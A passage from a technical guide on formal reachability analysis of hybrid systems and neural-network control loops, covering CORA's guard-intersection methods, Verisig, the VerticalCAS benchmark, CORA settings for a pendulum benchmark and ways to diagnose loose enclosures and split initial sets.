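The algorithm computes one reachable set after another in the current mode and checks each for overlap with the guards. When it finds an overlap, it encloses the overlapping states, applies the reset and starts a new analysis in the target mode. It continues to analyze the old mode until no states are left inside that mode's invariant. Althoff and colleagues call the intersection with the guard the most challenging part of the computation.

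Suppose the current set is a zonotope with centre 0 and generators (1, 1) and (0.5, 0), and the guard is the line x₁ = 0. The points of the zonotope are

x₁ = β₁ + 0.5β₂ and x₂ = β₁.

On the guard, β₁ = −0.5β₂, so x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If we enclose the zonotope in its bounding box, [−1.5, 1.5] × [−1, 1], and then intersect the box with the guard, we get [−1, 1] for x₂. This interval is twice the correct length, and the new mode starts from it.

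In two dimensions, the exact cut of a zonotope by a line is a line segment, which is also a zonotope. In higher dimensions, the exact cut by a hyperplane usually isn't a zonotope. For example, cutting the cube [−1, 1]³ with the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 gives a triangle with corners (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and a triangle has none, so we have to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope before the zonotope methods can continue.

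The bouncing ball shows the problem with timing. If we drop it from a height between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, it hits the ground between 0.440 and 0.463 seconds later. With time steps of 0.005 seconds, five consecutive sets touch the guard. If each set starts its own branch, and each branch touches the guard in four steps at each later bounce, there are 20 branches after the second bounce and 80 after the third. Smaller time steps make the sets thinner but increase the number that touch the guard, to 23 at the first bounce with steps of 0.001 seconds.

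We can merge the five pieces into one set to limit the number of branches. However, the merged set also covers states between the pieces that no run reaches. Its states also jumped at different times, so the analysis in the new mode starts from an interval of times instead of a single instant. These intervals grow with each jump, and the third bounce can happen anywhere between 1.595 and 1.677 seconds.

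Hybrid zonotopes can instead store many pieces in one set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies them to controllers with memory (see "Other tools and set representations for the same task").

### How CORA crosses a guard

CORA offers seven methods. The last column lists the guards each method supports, according to Althoff and colleagues. "Polytopes" includes boxes, zonotopes and other sets with flat faces. Level sets are the solutions of a nonlinear equation or inequality.

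| Setting in CORA | Method | Supported guards |
|---|---|---|
| polytope | Convert the sets to polytopes, cut them and enclose the corners | Polytopes |
| conZonotope | Cut the sets as constrained zonotopes and enclose the union | Polytopes |
| zonoGirard | Bound the cut along chosen directions | Neither type |
| nondetGuard | Enclose all sets that touch the guard, then cut the enclosure | Polytopes |
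| hyperplaneMap | Move the set onto the guard under a constant flow | Neither type |
| pancake | Slow the flow near the guard until the set is flat | Neither type |
| levelSet | Enclose the cut in a polynomial zonotope | Level sets |

This list shows three methods as supporting neither type, probably because they need a hyperplane (a flat guard described by one linear equation) and the list has no separate column for hyperplanes. These methods are worth testing on a small model first.

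#### Cutting the set

The polytope method is the most direct, but it must compute the corners of the intersection. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners (1,024 for ten states), so this method suits plants with few states. Constrained zonotopes avoid the conversion to polytopes because they can represent a cut exactly, as in the analysis of ReLU networks. CORA can reduce the order of the sets before cutting them to save time.

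The method of Girard and Le Guernic, zonoGirard, computes how far the intersection extends in certain directions without constructing the intersection itself. For a direction d and a guard n·x = γ, it maps each point x of the zonotope to the pair (n·x, d·x). The result is a zonotope in the plane, and the bounds on d·x are its values where the line n·x = γ enters and leaves this zonotope. In the example above, this gives exactly −0.5 and 0.5 for x₂. The problem stays two-dimensional however many states the plant has, which makes the method attractive for larger plants with flat guards.

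When the guard is a wide region, like the thermostat's band from 22 to 23 degrees, many consecutive reachable sets overlap it. Althoff and colleagues recommend the nondetGuard method for such guards because it encloses all of these sets before intersecting them with the guard, and so computes far fewer intersections.

All four methods return one or more hyperrectangles (boxes that may be rotated). CORA can align the boxes with the coordinate axes, with the flow, or with the directions in which the set varies most (found by principal component analysis). It can also compute several boxes and intersect them.

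The box's orientation matters for a neural control loop, where the set also contains the held control input. An axis-aligned box loses the dependency between state and input, and this loss made the enclosure explode in the previous section. Rotating the box can preserve a linear dependency but not a curved one.

#### Mapping without cutting

The method of Althoff and Krogh, hyperplaneMap, replaces the plant's motion near the guard with a constant flow. Under a constant flow f, a point x reaches the guard n·x = γ after a time of (γ − n·x)/(n·f), and lands at

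x + f · (γ − n·x)/(n·f).

This formula is affine in x, so it maps a zonotope to a zonotope. It also covers all crossing times at once, so the set doesn't split into several sets.

For example, if we move the earlier zonotope left so that its centre is (−2, 0) and set the flow to (1, 1), each starting point (x₁, x₂) reaches the line x₁ = 0 with second coordinate x₂ − x₁ = 2 − 0.5β₂, which lies in [1.5, 2.5]. Starting from the bounding box would give [−0.5, 4.5], which is five times as long. The difference again comes from dependency, because β₁ moves both coordinates equally and so cancels in x₂ − x₁.

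The flow of a real plant isn't constant, so a proof must bound the error from assuming that it is. The mapping works best when the set is small and crosses the guard quickly. It works badly when the flow is almost parallel to the guard, because n·f is close to zero and the crossing takes a long time. If some runs only graze the guard and turn back, the formula doesn't apply to them.

The pancake method multiplies the flow by the distance to the guard, which slows each run as it approaches the guard without changing its path. States in front slow down first and those behind catch up, so the set becomes flat and can often cross the guard in a single time step. This avoids most of the pieces that a crossing over many steps would produce. However, the scaled plant is nonlinear even if the original plant was linear, because its flow is a product of two functions of the state. Time also runs at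 a different rate for each state, which is a disadvantage if the next control update has to happen at a fixed time.

#### Curved guards

A robot that changes mode when it enters a circular zone has a curved guard. For curved guards, CORA lists only levelSet, which uses a method by Kochdumper and Althoff. It returns a polynomial zonotope, which can bend along the guard. Enclosing the circle in a polygon would allow the methods for flat guards, but runs could then jump before they reach the zone, and the computed reachable set would have to include those jumps.

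#### Plants with many components

When each component of a plant has its own modes, the number of combined modes grows exponentially with the number of components. Althoff and colleagues give the example of 15 components with ten modes each, which have 10¹⁵ combined modes. CORA therefore constructs a combined mode only when the reachable set enters it. At present, it can do this only if all components have linear dynamics.

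### Networks rewritten as hybrid automata

Hybrid automata can also be used to analyse the network itself. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) converts a sigmoid or tanh network into a hybrid automaton and combines it with the plant's automaton. An existing tool for hybrid systems can then analyse the whole loop without a separate method for networks.

The conversion relies on the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. Suppose z is the weighted sum that enters a neuron. The function y(s) = σ(zs) starts at y(0) = 0.5, ends at y(1) = σ(z), and satisfies

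y′ = z · y · (1 − y).

Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. For z = 2, y rises from 0.5 to σ(2) ≈ 0.881. For tanh, the equation is y′ = z(1 − y²), and y starts at zero.

Each neuron in a layer needs two variables, the constant z and the changing y. When the artificial time reaches 1, a jump can compute the weighted sums for the next layer, which reuses the same variables. For a network with L layers of N neurons each, Ivanov and colleagues obtain a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N states. The jumps depend only on the artificial time, so all runs take them at the same time, which avoids the guard problems above.

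The drawback of the conversion is that it adds many states. A hidden layer of 500 neurons, as in the controller of the unicycle benchmark, would need 1,000 states in addition to the plant's four. Schilling and colleagues point this out and add that the conversion does not work for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron has a kink at zero, so its automaton would need a guard that depends on the neuron's input, and different runs could have inputs on different sides of zero. But Schilling and colleagues credit Verisig with preserving dependencies, because it uses a single Taylor-model computation for both the network and the plant.

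Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on two tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning problem, they proved that the network drives an underpowered car up a hill. In the second task, they proved that a quadrotor reaches its goal without hitting obstacles when controlled by a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller. They also compared Verisig with an approach that replaces each sigmoid with straight line segments and solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. At a similar accuracy, the optimisation approach was faster for small networks and those with few layers. But its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because each extra layer repeats the same kind of computation.

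In the paper, Ivanov and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can always decide whether the outputs of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer satisfy a condition, given interval bounds on the inputs and some technical assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about exponentials in number theory, is true. These results concern the network alone and provide little information about practical speed. "Other tools and set representations for the same task" covers the successor, Verisig 2.0.

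### Controllers that choose from a list

A network can also make the control loop switch modes by choosing between discrete commands. VerticalCAS, one of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, is a simplified collision avoidance system for aircraft. As an intruder approaches, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories every second, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The benchmark description gives these rates in feet per second, which must be an error because 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound.

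The controller consists of nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The previous advisory determines which network is active. Its inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The network computes nine scores, and the advisory with the highest score (the argmax) becomes the new one.

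For a set of states, several advisories may be possible. We can rule out advisory 2 if advisory 1 always has a higher score, and for this we should look at the difference between the scores rather than at their ranges. Suppose the enclosure gives the scores

1 + 0.5β₁ and 0.3 + 0.5β₁ + 0.1β₂.

The ranges of the two scores, [0.5, 1.5] and [−0.3, 0.9], overlap. But the first score minus the second is 0.7 − 0.1β₂, which is at least 0.6, so the first score is always higher. If more than one advisory remains possible, the analysis has to branch, and each branch continues with a different network.

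The pilot also chooses an acceleration. After "do not descend", for instance, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. With up to three options per second, there can be up to 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. The organisers also allow tools to consider only one acceleration per step, either the middle one or the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

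At the start, the intruder is between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft, which descends at one of four speeds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach obtained these results, with computing times in seconds:

| Descent (ft/s) | Acceleration | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Middle | Verified | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 |
| 22.5 | Middle | Verified | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 |
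| 25.5 | Middle | Falsified | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| 28.5 | Middle | Falsified | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 19.5 | Worst | Verified | 0.118 | 0.269 | – |
| 22.5 | Worst | Falsified | 0.061 | 0.204 | – |
| 25.5 | Worst | Falsified | 0.042 | 0.030 | – |
| 28.5 | Worst | Falsified | 0.032 | 0.040 | – |

The tools' results agree wherever they can be compared, and every run took less than half a second. But neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this combination of discrete time and several controllers, so both teams wrote custom code for the benchmark. CROWN-Reach computed bounds on the scores and checked that only one advisory was possible at each step. Its proofs therefore needed no branching, and the benchmark is a weak test of how well tools handle a set that spans a switching boundary.

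Half of the results in the table also don't test the networks, because no controller could satisfy the requirement at initial descent speeds of 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The strongest acceleration that any advisory allows is g/3, or about 10.7 ft/s². If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, then even with this acceleration from the first second, the separation after two seconds is only 99.5 feet at the lower speed and 93.5 feet at the higher one.

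At 22.5 ft/s, the result depends on the pilot's choice of acceleration. The requirement provably holds for the middle acceleration but fails under the worst one, so the full requirement is false. At 19.5 ft/s, both variants passed, but this doesn't quite prove the requirement for all choices. Coming closer now may trigger a stronger advisory a second later, so the choice that looks worst at each step may not lead to the worst sequence. A complete proof would also have to cover the other sequences or show that they cannot be worse.

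Jiang studied a case in which the analysis did branch. She trained networks to imitate two hybrid automata, the thermostat and a reactor with two cooling rods. At regular intervals, the network chooses which differential equation the plant follows next. If the network's output set contains more than one choice, the analysis continues with each of them. For the thermostat, 21 periods with two choices each allow more than two million sequences, but her plots show a peak of only about a dozen branches, and about thirty for the reactor. The counts stayed low evidently because most sets lay well away from the switching boundary.

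The set representation made a large difference to the cost:

| Plant | Set representation | Mean time (s) | Area, time and temperature | Area, time and rod clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Boxes | 0.88 | 11.1 | – |
| Thermostat | Polytopes stored by their corners | 2.54 | 6.8 | – |
| Reactor | Boxes | 6.97 | 8,227 | 49.0 |
| Reactor | Polytopes stored by their corners | 93.4 | 8,088 | 5.8 |

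For the reactor, polytopes took 13 times as long and hardly improved the temperature bounds. They did improve the bounds on the clock that records how long a rod has been out of use, which in the original automaton determines whether the rod is available again. The system is safe if the enclosure contains no bad states. The converse, which Jiang also states, is false in general because a safe system's enclosure can contain bad states that no run reaches.

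### Neural controllers on plants with guards

In the thermostat and reactor experiments, the network replaced the guards that switched the plant's mode when its temperature reached a threshold. The network's output determined when the plant switched, and switches could occur only at regular times. Proofs for a neural controller on a plant that keeps its own guards and resets are hard to find.

Although the competition's title includes "Continuous and Hybrid Systems Plants", 11 of the 12 benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe have plants with a single differential equation and no guards or resets. In the twelfth, VerticalCAS, the controller switches. Jiang found no suitable benchmarks, so she built her own test cases in 2023. Ivanov and colleagues include guards and resets in their definition of the plant, so Verisig can accept such plants in principle, but their experiments mainly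 test the conversion of the network.

The closest results concern discrete-time plants that follow different linear equations in different regions. According to Schilling and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues showed in 2018 how to compute exact reachable sets for such plants with ReLU controllers, as unions of polytopes whose number may grow exponentially. VenMAS, a tool for systems with several agents, makes the same assumption about the plant. Neither method has to determine when a run crosses a guard between steps, because a discrete-time plant can change mode only at a step.

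CORA supports both hybrid automata and neural control loops, but combining them is not a standard case. Its class for neural control loops requires a plant from one of the continuous system classes, which do not include hybrid automata. Althoff and colleagues allow any of the continuous classes as the dynamics of a mode, and the neural control loop is formally one of them, so one could try to put a complete loop inside each mode. The controller's clock and the held input would then have to continue across every jump, and it is unclear whether the implementation does this.

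Suppose a network reads the bouncing ball's state every 0.1 seconds, and its output is too weak to change the motion noticeably. At 1.6 seconds, balls dropped from below 0.956 metres have already bounced for the third time and are rising at about 1.8 m/s. The others are still falling, at between 1.8 and 2.4 m/s. A convex set around both groups also contains states in which the ball hovers just above the ground, and the network's response to those states could dominate the enclosure even though no run reaches them. Keeping the groups apart avoids this, but the analysis then has to enclose the network's output twice and follow both branches until the falling group has bounced too.

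## Setting up a run in CORA

The methods described so far have many parameters to choose, such as the time step and the number of generators to keep. Althoff and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on these choices. Poor settings can make an enclosure too large to be useful when better ones would have given a reasonable result.

The single pendulum from the 2026 competition is a good first case because it has only two states and CORA can prove that it meets its requirement. The current version, CORA v2026, came out in October 2025 (Technische Universität München, *CORA v2026*, 2025). Analysing networks requires MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox and the converter for ONNX, a common file format for networks. The command runTestSuite('nn') checks the installation. Althoff and colleagues tested this version with MATLAB R2024b and have seen numerical results vary between MATLAB versions,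 so a proof with a tiny margin is worth repeating in R2024b.

### The plant and the requirement

The pendulum is a ball of mass m on a massless rod of length L, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque T. If θ is the angle from the upright position and c the friction coefficient, the equation of motion is

θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ′)/(mL²).

Sasaki and colleagues set m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1. With the states x₁ = θ and x₂ = θ′, this becomes

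x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = 2 sin(x₁) + 8T.

Note that g is 1 here. Someone who enters the usual 9.81 analyses a pendulum with almost ten times the gravity.

The initial angle lies between 1 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and the initial angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1. The competition's results table lists this as a "reach" instance, even though the angle must stay in the range for the whole interval.

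The script below uses the calls documented in the manual. Its numerical settings are a first guess, not the ones CORA's team used in the competition.

```
% nn is the imported network
f   = @(x,u) [x(2); 2*sin(x(1)) + 8*u(1)];
sys = neurNetContrSys(nonlinearSys(f), nn, 0.05);

params.tFinal = 1;
params.R0 = polyZonotope([1.0875; 0.1], ...
                         [0.0875 0; 0 0.1], [], eye(2));

safe = interval([0; -Inf], [1; Inf]);
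spec = specification(safe, 'safeSet', interval(0.5, 1));

options.alg = 'lin';
options.tensorOrder = 2;
options.timeStep = 0.01;
options.taylorTerms = 4;
options.zonotopeOrder = 20;
options.nn.poly_method = 'regression';
options.nn.num_generators = 1000;

[R, res] = reach(sys, params, options, spec);
```

The initial set is a polynomial zonotope centred at (1.0875, 0.1). Its two generators are in the second argument, which holds the dependent generators. Putting them in the third argument would make them independent, and the analysis would lose part of the link between state and torque from the start.

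The last argument of the specification limits the requirement to the second half of the run. Without it, the requirement would apply at all times, and the analysis would end in the first step because some initial angles are already above 1 and CORA stops as soon as a requirement fails.

The result `res` is 1 if CORA confirms that the enclosure satisfies the requirement and 0 otherwise. On its own, a 0 only means "unknown". Even a tight enough enclosure can produce it, because CORA has only approximate containment checks for polynomial zonotopes, and these can fail to detect that a set is contained. Since v2026, the function `contains` also returns a certificate, which is false if the check could neither confirm nor rule out containment.

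CORA has a separate field for disturbances, params.W, but only for linear plants. For a nonlinear plant, we model them as extra inputs. If wind can change the pendulum's angular acceleration by up to 0.05, we add u(2) to the second equation and put the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 into params.U. If the network has N outputs, CORA treats the plant's first N inputs as control inputs and the rest as uncertain. If we swap u(1) and u(2) by mistake, CORA analyses a system in which the wind acts eight times as strongly and the network's torque has an eighth of its effect.

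Althoff and colleagues suggest modeling an unknown constant, such as a mass known only to within 10 percent, as an extra state with derivative zero. It should not be an uncertain input, because the analysis would then let it change at any moment. The network must ignore the extra state, which can be done with a column of zeros in its first weight matrix.

### Importing the network

CORA reads networks in the ONNX, NNet, YML and Sherlock formats and converts networks from MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox. The file often omits part of the controller, because many networks' outputs must still be shifted or scaled. In the competition's TORA benchmark, a cart with a rotating arm, the ReLU controller turns the network output f(x) into the input u = f(x) − 10, while the other two controllers use u = 11 f(x). In the unicycle benchmark, the controller subtracts 20 from both network outputs.

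The simplest solution is to append a linear layer to the network, with weight 1 and bias −10 for the first TORA controller. The spacecraft docking benchmark already includes its pre- and post-processing as linear layers. Such layers add no approximation error.

Inputs work the same way. Two of the adaptive cruise controller's five inputs, the set speed of 30 and the time gap of 1.4, are constant. A first layer with bias (30, 1.4, 0, 0, 0) supplies them, and its weights compute the other three inputs from the plant's states.

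Signs are easy to get wrong here. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, a tutorial for the tool NNV, describes one network input as the lead car's position minus the following car's, but the matrix beside it computes the opposite. The example network in the manual's closed-loop template ends with a ReLU layer, so its output is never negative. A controller built from this template could never bring the pendulum upright, because the pendulum starts at a positive angle and needs a negative torque to return.

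A short calculation helps check the import. The pendulum needs a constant acceleration of about −2.2 to get from an angle of 1.175 and a velocity of 0.2 to an angle of 1 within half a second. Gravity accelerates it the other way at about 1.8, so the torque must average about −0.5. If the imported network returns positive torques for the initial states, a sign or an offset is probably wrong.

It also helps to compare a few CORA simulations with runs in the controller's training environment. CORA's simulations alone cannot reveal a wrong offset, because they use the same imported network as the proof.

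### Simulate before trying to prove

For most competition benchmarks, CORA's team works in a fixed order, as Sasaki and colleagues describe:

1. Simulate random runs and look for a violation.
2. If a run violates the requirement, enclose this one run with reachability analysis.
3. If no run does, try to prove the requirement for the whole initial set.

This order saves time because simulations take little compute and a requirement that a run violates cannot be proved. The second item is necessary because a numerical solver only approximates the true motion. The analysis therefore starts again from the single initial state of the violating run, with any disturbance fixed to its values in that run. With no initial uncertainty, the enclosure is usually very thin. If it bounds the angle between 1.02 and 1.03 at 0.7 seconds, the violation is certain, whereas bounds of 0.99 and 1.03 would be inconclusive.

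CORA's function simulateRandom draws the initial states. Its fracVert setting controls what share come from the corners of the initial set, where extreme runs often start. For the pendulum, the corner with angle 1.175 and velocity 0.2 is the obvious one to try, because a run from there starts furthest out and moves outwards fastest. Another option, rrt, uses rapidly exploring random trees, a search method meant to spread runs over the whole reachable set.

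The simulations are useful even if they find no violation, because they show how loose the enclosure can be before the proof fails. If the limit on the angle is 1 and the highest simulated angle at 0.5 seconds is 0.9, the enclosure can exceed the simulated value by up to 0.1, but if the highest simulated angle is 0.995, the margin is only 0.005.

CORA's `verify` function checks a requirement automatically, but for dynamic systems it mainly supports linear plants. For a nonlinear neural control loop, the user calls `simulateRandom` and `reach`, then decides what to do with the results.

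### Settings for the plant

**Time step.** The time step can be shorter than the control period and should ideally divide it evenly. Shorter steps reduce the linearization error because the state moves less during each step. For the pendulum, the reduction is small. A single step of 0.05 seconds gives the error bound of 0.0079 calculated earlier, and using five steps of 0.01 seconds lowers the bound in the first step to 0.0072. Most of the error comes from the width of the initial set, which does not depend on the time step. More steps also mean more order reductions, so a very short step can make the enclosure larger.

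**Expansion order.** `tensorOrder` sets the order of the remainder. A value of 2 means a linear approximation with a second-order remainder, and 3 adds the quadratic terms to the approximation. Althoff and colleagues recommend 2 or 3. For strongly nonlinear plants, they recommend the `poly` algorithm (conservative polynomialization) with polynomial zonotopes.

Including the quadratic terms reduces the pendulum's error bound almost sixtyfold, but the linearization error is already small. An error of 0.0079 in the acceleration changes the velocity by at most 0.0004 over one control period, while the initial velocities differ by 0.2. Because the torque enters the equation with a factor of 8, an error of 0.001 in the network's output has the same effect. Unless the network's enclosure is already accurate to about 0.001, improving it is likely to help more than expanding the plant to a higher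 order.

By default, CORA bounds the remainder with interval arithmetic. Althoff and colleagues say that this step is often the slowest part of the analysis and that loose bounds can make the reachable set "explode". Taylor models can give tighter bounds but usually take longer to compute. Other settings, such as simplifying the formulas or evaluating them in parallel, only affect speed.

**Zonotope order.** A higher maximum order keeps more generators, so each reduction loses less precision, but it uses more memory and time. VeriVITAL's *Neural ODEs*, another NNV tutorial, gives 20 to 50 as typical. It describes the setting as a maximum number of generators, but the order is that number divided by the dimension. The pendulum has three dimensions, counting its two states and the held torque, so an order of 20 allows 60 generators.

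A separate setting, errorOrder, reduces the set only for computing the approximation error, which involves multiplying generators together. Sixty generators have 1,830 products of two and 37,820 products of three. An errorOrder of 5 leaves 15 generators, which have 120 and 680. This makes the error bound somewhat looser but keeps all 60 generators in the set itself. In an example with two states, Althoff and colleagues use 50 for the maximum order, 20 for intermediate results and 10 for the error.

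Restructuring turns independent generators back into dependent ones. It is off by default, and the user turns it on by setting its volume threshold, `maxPolyZonoRatio`. The setting `maxDepGenOrder` then limits the number of dependent factors after restructuring to 20 per dimension by default, or 60 for the pendulum. More factors preserve more dependencies, but every later quadratic map then multiplies more terms. Both settings apply only when the `poly` algorithm is used with polynomial zonotopes.

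CORA computes the matrix exponential of the linearized plant from a finite number of **Taylor terms** and encloses the remainder. For the pendulum with steps of 0.01 seconds, the terms after the fourth contribute less than one ten-millionth, so adding more would make no practical difference.

The setting `maxError` limits the approximation error in each dimension, and CORA splits the set when the error exceeds the limit. By default there is no limit. Setting a finite limit can help detect a growing error, because CORA prints "split" whenever it splits a set. With a limit of 0.02 for the pendulum's second equation, CORA would print this message when the error had grown to about two and a half times its initial value.

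### Settings for the network

The manual lists two main settings for passing a set through a network. poly_method selects whether CORA approximates the activation functions by regression, by a Taylor expansion, or by a method called singh, presumably named after Singh, whose linear formulas were described earlier. Given the earlier results, regression is the natural choice for sigmoid and tanh. num_generators is the number of generators above which CORA reduces the order. The manual's example uses 1,000.

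Neither setting controls whether an individual layer uses lines or quadratics. Althoff and colleagues refer to the documentation of the function `evaluate` for further options. Quadratics are usually more precise but multiply the number of generators, so they are the better first choice for a small controller with one or two hidden layers. A deeper controller usually needs lines in its later layers.

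### What adaptive tuning does

Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff developed a way to tune the plant settings automatically. CORA offers it for nonlinear plants as lin-adaptive, which linearizes the dynamics, and poly-adaptive, which keeps higher-order terms. With either, users don't have to choose the time step, the expansion order, the number of Taylor terms, the zonotope orders or the error limit. For linear plants, Technische Universität München had already added a fully automatic algorithm in v2020. The manual lists no adaptive option for discrete-time nonlinear plants or for plants with additional algebraic equations.

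In a neural control loop, adaptive tuning does not choose how to approximate the activation functions, because the network settings are separate. The user has to make that choice, and it is the more important one in the pendulum, where a small torque error matters as much as the whole linearization error. Adaptive tuning is still a good way to start, since it removes about ten settings from the search. If the enclosure is still too loose, the network is the next thing to examine.

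CORA's team fine-tuned the parameters for every benchmark, so the competition results do not show how well CORA works without that tuning. The toolbox includes results from the last competition in the folder examples/ARCHcompetition, and the code for all tools is public. Someone whose plant is similar to one of the benchmarks can start from that benchmark's settings.

### Finding the cause of a loose enclosure

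When a proof fails although every simulation is safe, it helps to compare the width of the enclosure with the spread of the simulated runs over time. Some growth is real, such as the 0.01 that differences in velocity alone add to the range of angles during the pendulum's first control period. Only growth beyond the spread of the simulations suggests an error, and even then the simulations may have missed an extreme run.

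The timing of the excess narrows down its cause. The torque is constant between updates, so if the range widens there but the simulations don't spread as much, the excess comes from the plant's approximation. A network error appears first in the torque, whose range suddenly becomes much wider than in the simulations at an update. The states cannot jump, because the torque only changes their acceleration, so their range starts to widen faster after the update. If the state set itself suddenly grows at an update, an order reduction is more likely the cause.

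Shrinking the initial set also helps to identify why an enclosure is too loose. If we make the set ten times smaller, the linearization error becomes about a hundred times smaller, so the enclosure should shrink by more than a factor of ten if that error is the main cause. Losses from order reduction stay roughly proportional to the size of the set. If the final enclosure is exactly ten times smaller, the more likely causes are order reduction, lost dependencies, and ReLU neurons that still switch within the smaller set.

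Checking the plant's equations can rule out a cause without another run. In the docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues found that CORA's reachable set explodes over time while the simulations look stable. The plant is linear, so linearization cannot be the reason. The remaining possible causes are the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, and the precision lost over 40 control periods, starting from a set 36 units wide in both position coordinates.

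The last column of the table shows whether a diagnosis comes from a source or follows from how the algorithms work.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess widening between control updates | Plant approximation error | tensorOrder 3, or the algorithm poly | Follows from the algorithm |
| Torque range much too wide right after an update | Network error, or a lost link between state and input | Another poly_method, more generators | Follows from the algorithm |
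| Steady widening by a similar factor in each period | Order reduction or lost dependencies | Higher zonotopeOrder and num_generators | Follows from the algorithm |
| Polynomial zonotopes lose accuracy over many steps | Growing independent part | Turn on restructuring | Althoff and colleagues |
| Set explodes within a few steps | Loose bounds on the remainder | Taylor models instead of intervals | Althoff and colleagues |
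| CORA prints "split" | Approximation error above the limit | Check maxError and the width of the set | Althoff and colleagues |
| Set explodes over many periods, simulations stable | Several possible, fewer if the plant is linear | Smaller initial set, for comparison | Symptom from Sasaki and colleagues, causes from the algorithm |
| Analysis stops in the first step | Requirement active too early | Add a time interval to the specification | Follows from the algorithm |
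| A simulated run leaves the enclosure | Different models in simulation and proof, or a bug | Check scaling, input order and control period | Follows from the definition of an enclosure |

A simulated run outside the enclosure is the most serious of these symptoms, because a sound analysis encloses every run, apart from tiny numerical errors in the simulation. We cannot trust any proof from the same set-up until we find the cause.

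It is best to change one setting at a time and record the highest angle at 0.5 seconds, when the pendulum's requirement begins. If doubling the zonotope order barely changes this angle, order reduction is not the main source of over-approximation, and a further increase would only make the run slower. If no setting helps, the remaining options are to split the initial set or retrain the controller (see "What to do when the result is unknown").

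## What to do when the result is unknown

If simulations find no violation and better settings don't help, the next things to try are splitting the initial set, refining the network's approximation and changing the type of polynomial. Retraining the controller takes more effort, and proving a weaker claim is the last resort.

### Splitting the initial set

If the initial set is split and every piece passes, the requirement holds for the full set. If any piece has a violating run, the requirement is false. A piece that stays unknown at least narrows the search for such a run to a small region.

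Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces approximation errors. But dividing the ranges of n state variables into k parts each gives kⁿ pieces, and each piece needs its own run. With three parts per variable, two variables need 9 runs, four need 81, six need 729 and twelve need 531,441. Variables that start at an exact value aren't included in n, since they have no range to divide.

In the 2026 competition, the tools therefore split some dimensions more finely than others. Sasaki and colleagues list these divisions for successful proofs:

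| Benchmark | Tool | Parts per uncertain dimension | Pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 | 2.9 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67.3 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 824.7 |
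| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 3,465.8 |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the three positions finely and did not split two of the three velocities. Splitting each of the six dimensions into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces, which would take about ten days at the same speed. The best split also depends on the tool. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach split the two angles most finely, while JuliaReach split the second angular velocity most finely.

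A simple way to choose which dimension to split is to halve each one in turn, analyse the halves for a few control periods and keep the split that narrows the critical quantity most. Always splitting the widest dimension needs no trial runs, but widths are hard to compare when one state is in metres and another in radians.

The position of the cut can matter more than the number of pieces. In an earlier example, the plant was x⁺ = x + u and the controller was u = −1.5x, built from the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x). With linear approximations, the enclosure of [−ρ, ρ] grew by a quarter each period, although the magnitude of the actual state halves. If we cut the interval at zero, neither neuron switches within a piece, so the analysis is exact from then on. If we cut it into three equal pieces, the middle one still contains zero, and after five periods its enclosure is wider than the original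 interval.

Recursive splitting saves runs by dividing only the pieces that fail. If one half fails at each level and the other passes, ten levels take 21 runs, while dividing the whole set into pieces of the smallest size takes 1,024. The verifier α,β-CROWN also removes the parts of a piece that cannot contain a violation. Its developers write in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this can cut the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove stability.

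Network verifiers can also split at a neuron, so that a ReLU is linear on each side of the cut. PyRAT, for example, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ReLU networks. In a control loop, neuron splits multiply because the network runs again in every period. One split per period gives over a million pieces after 20 periods, unless some are empty. In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) write that splitting is particularly computationally demanding in closed loops because of this repeated evaluation. Their method tightens the enclosure of the network without splitting any set.

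### Refining the neurons that matter most

Kochdumper and colleagues chose by hand which layers got quadratics. Ladner and Althoff automate this choice and make it for individual neurons:

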